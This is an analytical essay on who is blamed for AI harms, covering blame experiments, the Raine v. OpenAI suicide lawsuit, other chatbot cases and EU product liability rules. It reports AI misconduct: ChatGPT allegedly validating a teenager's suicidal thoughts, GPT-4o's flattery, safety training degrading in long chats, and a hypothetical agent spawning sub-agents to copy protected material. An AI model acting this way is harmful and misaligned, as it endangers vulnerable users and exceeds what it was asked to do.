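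When Henry ordered the hack in Study 4, participants rated him the strongest cause of the losses. Yet when asked how likely the same losses would have been without him, they put the likelihood at 58.8 out of 100, compared with about 24 for the same order in Study 2. They may have thought that somebody else would eventually have misused an AI that its developer knew to be dangerous. Some may also have misread the question. Either way, participants apparently considered more than whether the harm depended on Henry when they called him a cause.

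### How blame can shape judgments of control

Blaming someone can influence whether people judge that person to be the cause of harm. Alicke (1992), in *Culpable Causation*, described a speeding driver's accident. People named the driver as the main cause more often when he was rushing to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary present for his parents, although his reason had no bearing on how the accident happened.

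*Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) develops this idea into a general theory called the culpable control model. In this model, people judge how much control someone had by looking at the links between that person's mind, behaviour and the consequences. They ask whether the person acted freely and on purpose, how much the action contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. Someone who did not foresee the harm can still seem to have had control if observers think any reasonable person would have foreseen it.

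People also consider how somebody came to lack control. In Alicke's example, a person locks himself out of the house with an appliance running and so causes a fire. He could not get back in to switch it off, but he was responsible for the locked door. This may explain why participants so heavily blamed the developer that skipped its tests, since it had less reason to expect the hack only because it had not run them.

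The reasoning described so far is fairly sensible. But in the model, people also react emotionally to an event and to those involved, and then tend to interpret the evidence so that it supports blaming whoever provoked the worst reaction. They may exaggerate that person's control, accept weaker evidence or look for facts that fit. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) calls this "blame validation".

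In one experiment, participants read about a homeowner who shot a man he took for a burglar. Some learned that the victim was a violent criminal, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter and had come to collect some clothes. The second group rated details such as the two beers the homeowner had drunk as playing a larger part in the shooting. These ratings did not account for the differences in blame. Alicke infers that people reacted to the outcome first and then adjusted their view of the causes to match.

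If people judge AI companies in the same way, they sometimes believe a company could have prevented the harm because they blame it, rather than the other way round. This effect should be strongest for companies people already dislike. The story in Study 4 may have encouraged it by giving the developer an unattractive motive, beating its competitors. However, a developer that has seen a worrying test result has more reason to expect trouble, which is enough to explain the high foreseeability rating in that version even if emotion played no part. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the test result the same and changing only the motive.

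### Programming and the developer's share

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, looked more directly at how the developer's apparent control relates to blame. They ran three studies with 1,153 people in the United States. In the first, an AI system rejected a job applicant. In the other two, an emergency room's AI system classified a patient as non-critical, leaving the patient to wait eight hours. Participants rated blame from 0 to 6 for the AI, its developer and its user (the firm or hospital that had adopted it).

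Participants also explained their ratings of the AI in their own words, and the researchers sorted 993 of these explanations by theme. People who mentioned the system's programming, for example by writing that it had only done what its programmers told it to, blamed the AI 1.02 points less than other participants did and the developer 0.51 points more (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.25 to 0.78). Those who stressed how the system was used blamed its user more and its developer less.

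This is the best evidence here that people who see an AI as programmed hold its maker more responsible, but it is modest. The whole statistical model, including the story details, explained only about a tenth of the variation in blame for developers. The link is also a correlation, and participants gave their ratings before explaining them. Some may therefore have blamed the developer first and then mentioned programming to justify it, as the culpable control model would predict.

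The third study tried to change beliefs about control. Half of the participants read that the AI had learned whom to prioritise "without explicit rules" from its developers. Participants then rated how much control the developer had over the decision and whether somebody had programmed it. The added sentence accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in these answers and had no significant effect on blame. A fuller explanation might have a larger effect, but the result suggests that a company cannot change people's belief that its system is programmed just by mentioning that it learns from data.

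Unlike the bank experiments, Lima and colleagues also compared outcomes. In some versions the patient eventually got medication, and in others the patient died. The AI made the same decision on the same information in both cases, but in the third study the death raised average blame for the hospital from 4.35 to 5.17, for the developer from 4.02 to 4.47 and for the AI from 2.74 to 3.54. The study did not measure how foreseeable participants thought the outcome was, so it can't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias.

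Blame for the developer rose most when the AI gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as the applicant being a woman, while blame for the hospital rose most when the patient died. Lima and colleagues suggest that people blamed each party according to what it controlled, since a developer can influence how a system reaches decisions and a hospital decides where to use it. If so, lay people make finer distinctions than the phrase "the maker could have prevented it" implies.

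### Whether blame falls into a gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. When a machine learns its own rules, nobody may have enough control to be blamed fairly, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame. Specialists who say that developers cannot guarantee a model's behaviour in effect supply a premise for this argument.

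Carro and Lagnado write that their results run counter to the gap. Their participants rated the developer's blame at 82.2 even when the AI had chosen the crime by itself. In the other study, people who thought the AI deserved blame also blamed its developer slightly more, so the study found no sign that blaming an AI lets its developer escape blame. But Carro and Lagnado cite conflicting 2024 research by Minjoo Joo, in which people who attributed more of a mind to an AI blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

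These findings show that people usually find somebody to blame, but they do not refute Matthias, who was arguing about whether such blame is fair. The experiments also did not present participants with a real responsibility gap, which would require a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. A better test would involve a developer that encountered emergent misalignment in 2024, before researchers had reported it. If participants blamed that developer as heavily as one that had skipped its tests, it would be hard to defend their judgments as being about control.

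The AI does not always draw the most blame. In the bank experiments, it was blamed most, on average, only when the story included no developer and the user had not ordered the hack. In the third study by Lima and colleagues, the average ratings out of 6 were about 3.1 for the AI, 4.2 for its developer and 4.8 for the hospital. When a story names an organisation that built or chose the system, most people seem to blame that organisation more than the AI.

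### Whether the nearest person absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

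Study 4 seems to contradict this idea, because participants gave Henry less than half as much blame as the developer, even though he was the person closest to the AI and had left it unsupervised. But participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong. When the story left the developer out, Henry got 13 points more blame. After a real accident, an operator's mistake may be visible at once, while records of the developer's testing may emerge much later or not at all. OpenAI's first post about the flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, left out the testers' warning. Whether an operator becomes a crumple zone may therefore depend partly on who controls the information about a failure.

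Research on cars gives mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that people blamed the automated driver less than the human one when the two shared control and both made mistakes, but Matija Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. The first result fits Elish's idea better, but neither comparison shows how much blame the manufacturer would have received.

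The most recent test comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, published in November 2026 by Tin Trung Nguyen and colleagues. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident between the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person using it and the AI. Each juror judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Only 36 per cent assigned any fault to the AI in either of their two cases. The jurors reacted much less strongly than people in the bank experiments, perhaps because the shares of fault had to add up to 100 per cent and the jurors had first learned some legal tests of fault.

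The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again without it. Three jurors had first divided the blame for the leaked manuscript identically, giving 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One gave the AI's whole share to the company. Another increased the other three shares in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25 per cent and the user's to 45, and reduced the company's to 30.

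Whether blame "leaked" away from the company depends on what one thinks should have happened to the AI's share. If all of it belonged to the company, then blame leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 answers, or 73 per cent. The other standard keeps the remaining parties' relative shares unchanged. If the AI had a per cent of the fault and another party had s, that party's new share should be

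100s / (100 − a)

For the leaked manuscript, this formula assigns 11.8 per cent of the blame to the victim, 47.1 per cent to the company and 41.2 per cent to the user. By this standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 per cent.

The lower figure is the better evidence for a moral crumple zone, because the higher one includes people who only rescaled their answers. Even the lower figure may be too high, since some jurors would probably have changed their minds anyway, and no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list to show how many. Blame shifted to victims as well as users. One juror reasoned the opposite way, writing that if a machine cannot be held accountable, "its creator should bear the burden". Another had given the AI 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because it "wasn't directly involved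 in the deletion".

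## How courts decide what a chatbot's maker could have prevented

Mock jurors judge facts that researchers have written, but in a real lawsuit the two sides dispute what happened. Each side must also fit its account of what the company controlled into rules that judges developed for cars, drugs and machinery. The most prominent such case about a chatbot is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which two California parents filed on 26 August 2025. No jury appears to have heard it by early December 2026, so the parents' allegations remain unproven.

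### What the Raine family says OpenAI could have done

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for his parents, alleges that the chatbot, then running on GPT-4o, validated those thoughts, drew him away from his family and gave him practical help.

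The family says OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its moderation system, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. By March 2025 he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT. Yet OpenAI did not end the conversations, alert his parents or have a person review them. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT stop, because it already refused to reproduce copyrighted books.

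The comparison with copyright is not very strong, because a request for the full text of a named book is easier to recognise than a teenager's state of mind. The flagged messages are better evidence of what OpenAI could have prevented. Filters miss things, and by the family's account this one gave a self-harm score of 0 per cent to a photograph Adam sent on his last night. But it had hundreds of chances to identify a user in danger and needed to succeed only once. If its errors were independent, even a filter that caught one dangerous message in ten would miss 50 in a row only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Ordinary software can interrupt a conversation after several high-confidence flags, and OpenAI could have made that software dependable even though it could not guarantee what the model wrote.

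The family also accuses OpenAI of removing a protection. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests, including those involving self-harm. In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" when discussing mental health. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec in February 2025, it left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care in risky situations.

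These documents are less clear than the family suggests. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which does not obviously include every conversation with someone who feels suicidal. The 2025 version still prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers also write as though OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT by editing the Model Spec, but a statement of aims changes a model only through training or prompts, and the result can differ from the aims, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery. To connect the edits to Adam's conversations, the family will probably need OpenAI's training records or tests of different versions. On the other hand, if OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to stay in such conversations and it did, the company controlled that behaviour as it intended, and the family can fairly criticise the aim.

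### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described significant risk factors that began several years before he first used it. Carrier Management (2025) reported the further claim that Adam had told ChatGPT that trusted people had ignored him when he reached out to them.

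OpenAI also blamed the way the teenager used ChatGPT. It argued that he had disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. TechSpot quotes a passage attributing the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and notes that OpenAI's terms of service prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, though the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

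The claim of unforeseeable use is the weakest part of this defence. OpenAI had banned the use, which it could hardly have done without foreseeing it, and the Model Spec contained instructions for responding to users who felt suicidal. The argument about causation is stronger, because a long history of suicidal thoughts makes it harder to show what difference ChatGPT made. The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that OpenAI's safety training often worked, but also that an automated system repeatedly detected the danger in the conversations.

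### The admission about long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post titled *Helping people when they need it most*. The company wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", in a passage that Edelson PC quotes. For instance, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that goes against the safeguards after many messages.

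For the family, this statement is an admission that the product had a dangerous fault in ordinary use and that OpenAI had not told parents about it. OpenAI can use it to argue that it built safeguards that usually worked but failed for a technical reason it was trying to fix. Perhaps for that reason, Edelson PC also calls the explanation "a distraction" from the decision to drop the refusal rule, and adds that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The family can argue without contradiction that OpenAI both made a bad choice and knew of a technical weakness. But jurors who see the death mainly as a technical failure may judge the company less harshly than those who see it as the result of a choice.

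In its admission, OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time", without giving a date. The family's lawyers leave open whether it learned of it before releasing GPT-4o or in the months afterwards. If OpenAI learned of it after April 2025, the post would not prove that the company knew while Adam was using ChatGPT.

OpenAI might still have been able to find out earlier. In August 2025 it published results in which GPT-4o succeeded on 100 per cent of single prompts about self-harm instructions, but on only 73.5 per cent of conversations with several turns. The family infers that OpenAI had originally tested the model almost entirely with single prompts. Developers often choose difficult conversations for such tests, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations on the subject may have been lower. But at the 26.5 per cent failure rate in the published results, ten independent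 test conversations would have had a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one failure. If nobody ran such tests before the release, OpenAI's ignorance would have resulted from its choice of tests rather than from any deep unpredictability in the model.

### The legal questions

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how plaintiffs in such cases apply long-established doctrines to harm from conversations. The Raines rely mainly on negligence, which concerns whether the company took reasonable care, and strict product liability, which concerns whether the product was defective. Under strict liability, a careful company can still lose. The table lists what the family has to prove and how much each question depends on the model's controllability.

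| Question | What the family must establish | Role of controllability |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI owed users like Adam reasonable care | Small |
| Foreseeability and breach | A reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm and taken precautions that OpenAI left out | Large, because a precaution has to be feasible |
| Design defect | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design carried risks greater than its benefits | Small under the first test, large under the second |
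| Failure to warn | OpenAI gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or could have known about | Small, because a company can warn of a fault it cannot fix |
| Causation | OpenAI's conduct or product was a substantial factor in the death | Moderate, because the missing precaution must have been able to make a difference |

Duty and foreseeability are easier to establish in *Raine* than in some other cases. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it had no way of knowing about the planned attack and no legal obligation to alert anyone. The people harmed in that case took no part in the conversation with ChatGPT, whereas Adam was an OpenAI user, and the messages that his family treats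 as warnings were on the company's servers.

The design-defect claim requires the court to treat ChatGPT as a product. If it does, well-developed and potentially severe rules apply, according to a presentation on chatbot liability (George Mason University, 2026). If the court treats it as a service or a form of expression, the family would have to rely more on negligence, and OpenAI could argue that free-speech law protects the replies.

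California's consumer expectations test makes lay beliefs about control unusually important. The family argues that a reasonable consumer would not expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use. Under the test, the product has to meet that expectation, so OpenAI could not win merely by proving that experts consider it naive. OpenAI could instead argue that the test should not apply. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's supreme court reserved it for products whose safety ordinary users can judge from everyday experience. Whether people have such experience of chatbots is debatable, since most Americans in the Searchlight poll were wrong about how a chatbot produces its answers.

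Under the other test, courts compare risks with benefits and consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. They therefore can't avoid the dispute about control. The simplest alternative is the old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm, which OpenAI could probably have restored fairly reliably, though not perfectly. But a flat refusal may leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a compromise in which ChatGPT immediately displays a message saying that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. A separate program could display that message whenever the filter flagged a conversation, whatever the model wrote next.

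Causation would still be difficult to prove, because even complete control over ChatGPT's replies would not have given OpenAI control over what happened to Adam. To decide whether such a message or an alert to his parents would have saved him, jurors have to imagine how he and his family would have responded. Courts have often treated a suicide as the person's own act, which can break the legal connection with earlier wrongdoing, although there are exceptions.

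### Where the outcome enters a jury's reasoning

The flood experiment in Duluth suggests that jurors deciding a negligence claim will find it hard to set Adam's death aside. The 377 flagged messages look like a plain warning to anyone who knows he died. To judge how strong a warning they were at the time, jurors would need to know how many users with similar records came to no harm, which they can't learn from evidence about one user who died. That number matters less for precautions with little downside. A company can show a crisis message to a thousand people who don't need it without much harm or expense, but mistakenly calling the police on a thousand people would do real damage.

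Strict liability treats hindsight differently. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), which established the risk-benefit test in California, the state's supreme court wrote that jurors may decide "through hindsight" whether a design contains "excessive preventable danger". Jurors applying that test are supposed to consider what the accident revealed about the product, but they can still err by treating one terrible outcome as proof that the risk was high across all users.

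When a company changes its product after a death, jurors could easily conclude that it should have done so earlier. OpenAI, for example, announced parental controls after the Raines sued. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later precautions as proof of negligence, but its supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this restriction does not apply to strict liability. The Raines bring both kinds of claim, so the same jurors might hear about the controls for one and have to disregard them for the other.

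### Where the case stands

In early 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen M. Murphy granted a request to coordinate *Raine* with similar lawsuits. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Murphy paused them all until a trial judge took over. The combined proceeding deals with shared questions about whether GPT-4o was defective, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines.

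The number of cases has grown since then. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported in July that about two dozen lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had led people to suicide or other self-harm, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could take years. In October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and private plaintiffs filed five more lawsuits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' lawsuits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent assessments of the company's conduct.

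Blocking a user's account is the simplest kind of control, and a judge can order it before a verdict. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fuelled his delusions. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI could comply without changing how the model behaves, but it would find it much harder to obey an order that ChatGPT must never encourage a delusion.

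### Air Canada, Walters and Garcia

The decided cases are few and concern smaller harms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

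We can learn little about language models from *Moffatt*. The customer's conversation with the chatbot took place in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and the tribunal did not examine how the chatbot worked. It did not need to, because Air Canada had chosen to answer customers this way and offered no good evidence that it had taken care to make the answers accurate. An airline using a language model today could make the same mistake, and could avoid it even more simply by showing customers the text of the real policy.

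In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise another lawsuit, and it falsely stated that Walters was accused of embezzling money. The judge ruled for OpenAI partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about false answers and the journalist had soon established that this one was untrue. OpenAI had also presented evidence of its efforts to reduce errors, while Walters had not shown what a more careful developer would have done. Nor had Walters suffered any damage that the law would compensate.

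Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would sometimes invent things. The judge rejected this and said that finding a publisher negligent merely for knowing it can make mistakes would amount to strict liability. The ruling is the clearest judicial support so far for the specialists' point that some errors will remain however careful the developer is.

Air Canada lost and OpenAI won largely because of the precautions and warnings each could point to. The customer had good reason to trust an airline about its own fares, while the journalist had reasons to doubt ChatGPT and did. Neither ruling binds the court in *Raine*, and OpenAI's win in Georgia may not help it much in that case. A notice that answers may be inaccurate does not warn parents about emotional dependence, and a teenager in crisis is not in the same position as a journalist who can check a summary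 against the original. Unlike Walters, the Raines also propose specific precautions.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was closer to *Raine*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service offering conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that its output was protected speech. The ruling did not establish that Character Technologies could have prevented the death, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. A Politico writer quoted by George Mason University nonetheless called it AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". In January 2026 the company and its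 co-defendant Google agreed to settle, so the case ended without a verdict.

### Unpredictability as an excuse

Some argue that it is unfair to find a developer negligent for behaviour nobody could have predicted, because nobody could have known which precaution to take and the court would be punishing bad luck. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies Matthias's responsibility gap to AI agents, whose actions neither developers nor users can fully predict.

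Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, use an example to show how this could protect everyone involved from liability. A user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI, on its own, launches other AI agents that copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the AI, because it is not a legal person. The user gave a lawful instruction too general to count as an order to copy anything, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general tool with many lawful uses. They write that the AI's autonomy "becomes a shield". Both papers propose ways to prevent this result.

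The usual reply is that a developer who knows it cannot guarantee a model's behaviour has therefore foreseen that the model will sometimes misbehave. In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to fabricated court cases. Lawyers who submitted such cases to judges have pleaded that they did not know an AI could invent them. Restrepo and colleagues argue that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk", because a model can switch from reliable to false output at a calculable point.

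The paper's calculation adds little to its argument. It represents four kinds of content as short lists of numbers, and a drastically simplified model chooses, at each step, the kind that best matches the text so far. After six passages of correct legal analysis, the model switches to fabrication. The paper attributes this switch to the difficult legal question in the prompt. But with the numbers chosen, each part of that question scores fabrication 0.12 lower than correct analysis, and each correct passage scores it 0.08 higher, before weighting. The correct passages therefore cause the switch, and the hard question delays it. The paper stresses that real models are far more complicated. The long public record of invented cases better supports its conclusion, since a person can foresee a risk without knowing the mechanism.

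To show that a company was negligent, a plaintiff has to identify something it should have done differently. As the judge in *Walters* recognised, it is not enough that the company foresaw some failure. In *Raine*, OpenAI could fairly answer the complaint that it failed to prevent a particular sentence by saying that it could not have predicted that sentence. That would be a poor answer to the complaints that it tested too few long conversations, ignored its own filter's flags or failed to warn parents, because those complaints concern decisions people made about risks they could describe.

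Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look directly at the developer's decisions. Among other things, judges would examine a system's "safety architecture", the protections its developers built around it, as evidence of how much care they took. The developer's liability would then not depend on whether anyone could have predicted a particular output. But courts would examine these decisions after the harm, so hindsight could still distort their assessment.

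Krook goes further, proposing strict liability criminal offences for developers in cases of public harm and systemic risk, so that a prosecutor would not have to prove a guilty mind. Unpredictability would then matter much less as a defence. The rule would give developers a strong reason to keep uncontrollable systems out of dangerous settings, but it could also punish a company that had taken every known precaution.

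## What the European product liability rules assume about control

Strict liability for developers already exists in European civil law. Under rules dating from 1985, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces those rules and explicitly extends them to software, including AI systems. Its preamble calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" the fair division of risk in modern production. A company can't escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care, but it can still argue that its product was not defective.

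The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a guide by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a correction moved the start date, which is a day later in the text first published and in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Chatbots placed on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A chatbot can move to the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it, for instance with an update that increases the risk in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee. Courts will have to decide whether putting a new model behind an old chatbot counts as a substantial modification.

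### Software and information

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a company's servers, whereas a Californian court has yet to decide in *Raine* whether ChatGPT is a product. The directive also treats an AI system's developer as a manufacturer. It does not count information as a product, however, so it does not apply to the content of an e-book. It has no specific rule for chatbots, which are software that produces information.

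In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's maker could argue that a wrong answer is like that column. The user could reply that the software composed the answer as it ran, and that the directive recognises damage caused by software "through its execution". The user's argument seems stronger, since the chatbot produced the mistake itself rather than printing a writer's. Still, a company might win on this point before anyone discussed how well it controlled the model. This defence would not be available if an agent deleted somebody's family photographs, because the harm would not come from advice.

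The directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Air Canada customer who relied on an invented refund policy. A death like Adam Raine's is a kind of harm it covers.

### The safety people may expect

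A product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect" or than the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what people actually do expect. A poll showing that most people think chatbots look up their answers would not settle whether a chatbot is defective, and neither would a panel of engineers who consider some errors inevitable. Courts also consider how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it, and the needs of its intended users.

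Warnings help a company less under these rules than they helped OpenAI in the *Walters* defamation case. According to the preamble, a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe just by listing everything that might go wrong. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as predictable misuse by children. A company would therefore gain little by arguing that its terms of service prohibited a teenager from asking about suicide, and it can't use those terms to exclude its liability.

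The preamble also says that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should still be liable for any harm that results. This rejects the defence that nobody could have predicted what a model would do, because the company chose to sell something unpredictable. However, a preamble only guides how a law is interpreted, and the binding article merely lists a product's ability to keep learning among the circumstances that courts must consider. That fits a language model imperfectly, since its weights normally stay fixed after training, and a fault discovered months after release may have been in the weights all along.

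### Control as the power to update

Under the directive's definition, a manufacturer still controls a product as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through another company, even if it does not understand the product or cannot predict its behaviour. This kind of control lets a manufacturer steer or stop a system but not guarantee what it does. The makers of chatbots that run on company servers clearly have it. OpenAI used it when it changed GPT-4o's system prompt and then restored the earlier version.

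This definition matters because a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect came from software under its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A company that makes a sound chatbot dangerous by updating it therefore can't escape liability by showing that the original version was sound. The directive does not oblige companies to issue updates, and a better version does not by itself prove that the previous one was defective. The second rule protects companies from an inference that jurors in *Raine* might draw from OpenAI's later parental controls.

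When two companies share control, both can be liable. A business that puts its own name on a licensed chatbot counts as a manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model can be liable for a defective component. The injured person can claim full compensation from either. The developer is not liable if the defect is due to the business's design or instructions, which would presumably include a bad system prompt. If the business substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and then offers it to the public, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified model. The directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

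### Proof and the state of knowledge

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. With a language model, most of the relevant evidence is on the company's servers. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose that evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

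A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The European Union gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works inside. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but they allow a court to compensate someone even when no specialist can trace the failure to its source, which is usually the case for a single bad reply.

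The defence closest to the specialists' argument concerns the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company is not liable if it proves that, when it released the product or while it still controlled it, nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced accessible knowledge. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. A developer whose fine-tuning caused emergent misalignment in 2024 might have had a good defence under such a rule if it had withdrawn the model before researchers reported the phenomenon in February 2025. If it had kept the model in service and under its control, the defence would have become much weaker, because discoveries made during that period also count.

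### National versions

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and all 27 member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass them. When Reed Smith surveyed their progress less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

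Germany has since joined the countries that finished. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced that the Bundestag would vote on 8 October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported that the law had passed and would apply from 9 December. Nicolas added that courts would still have to work out when a software error justifies compensation. In countries that miss the deadline, injured people may have to wait, since a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone.

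National laws are supposed to match the directive closely, but the directive lets states drop the defence based on scientific knowledge in some circumstances. Finland has long excluded that defence and will continue to, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases. A company could therefore win a case in Germany and lose one in Finland over the same chatbot answer.

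### One harmful answer in 200,000

Suppose a company launches a general-purpose chatbot in Germany in January 2027. Before launch, the company ran 100,000 independent test conversations, kept full records and found no dangerous advice. The true rate of such advice is 1 in 200,000 conversations. In June, the chatbot tells a user to take far too much of a common medicine. The user does so and suffers organ damage.

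It is unsurprising that the tests found no failures. At that failure rate, 100,000 conversations would contain none about 61 per cent of the time, and the company would have needed about 600,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If the chatbot handles a million conversations a day, it gives dangerous advice about five times a day. The table shows how the court would probably answer the main questions, assuming it treats the chatbot's advice as the behaviour of software.

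| Question | What the answer depends on | Probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the user suffer damage that the directive covers? | The outcome | Yes |
| Was the chatbot defective? | The safety that the public may expect | Open to dispute |
| Did the defect cause the injury? | The outcome, with possible help from a presumption | Yes, if the user relied on the advice |
| Was the chatbot under the company's control in June? | The power to supply updates | Yes |
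| Could anyone have discovered the defect? | The most advanced knowledge accessible | Yes |
| Did the company test carefully? | Its conduct | Yes, but this is not a defence |

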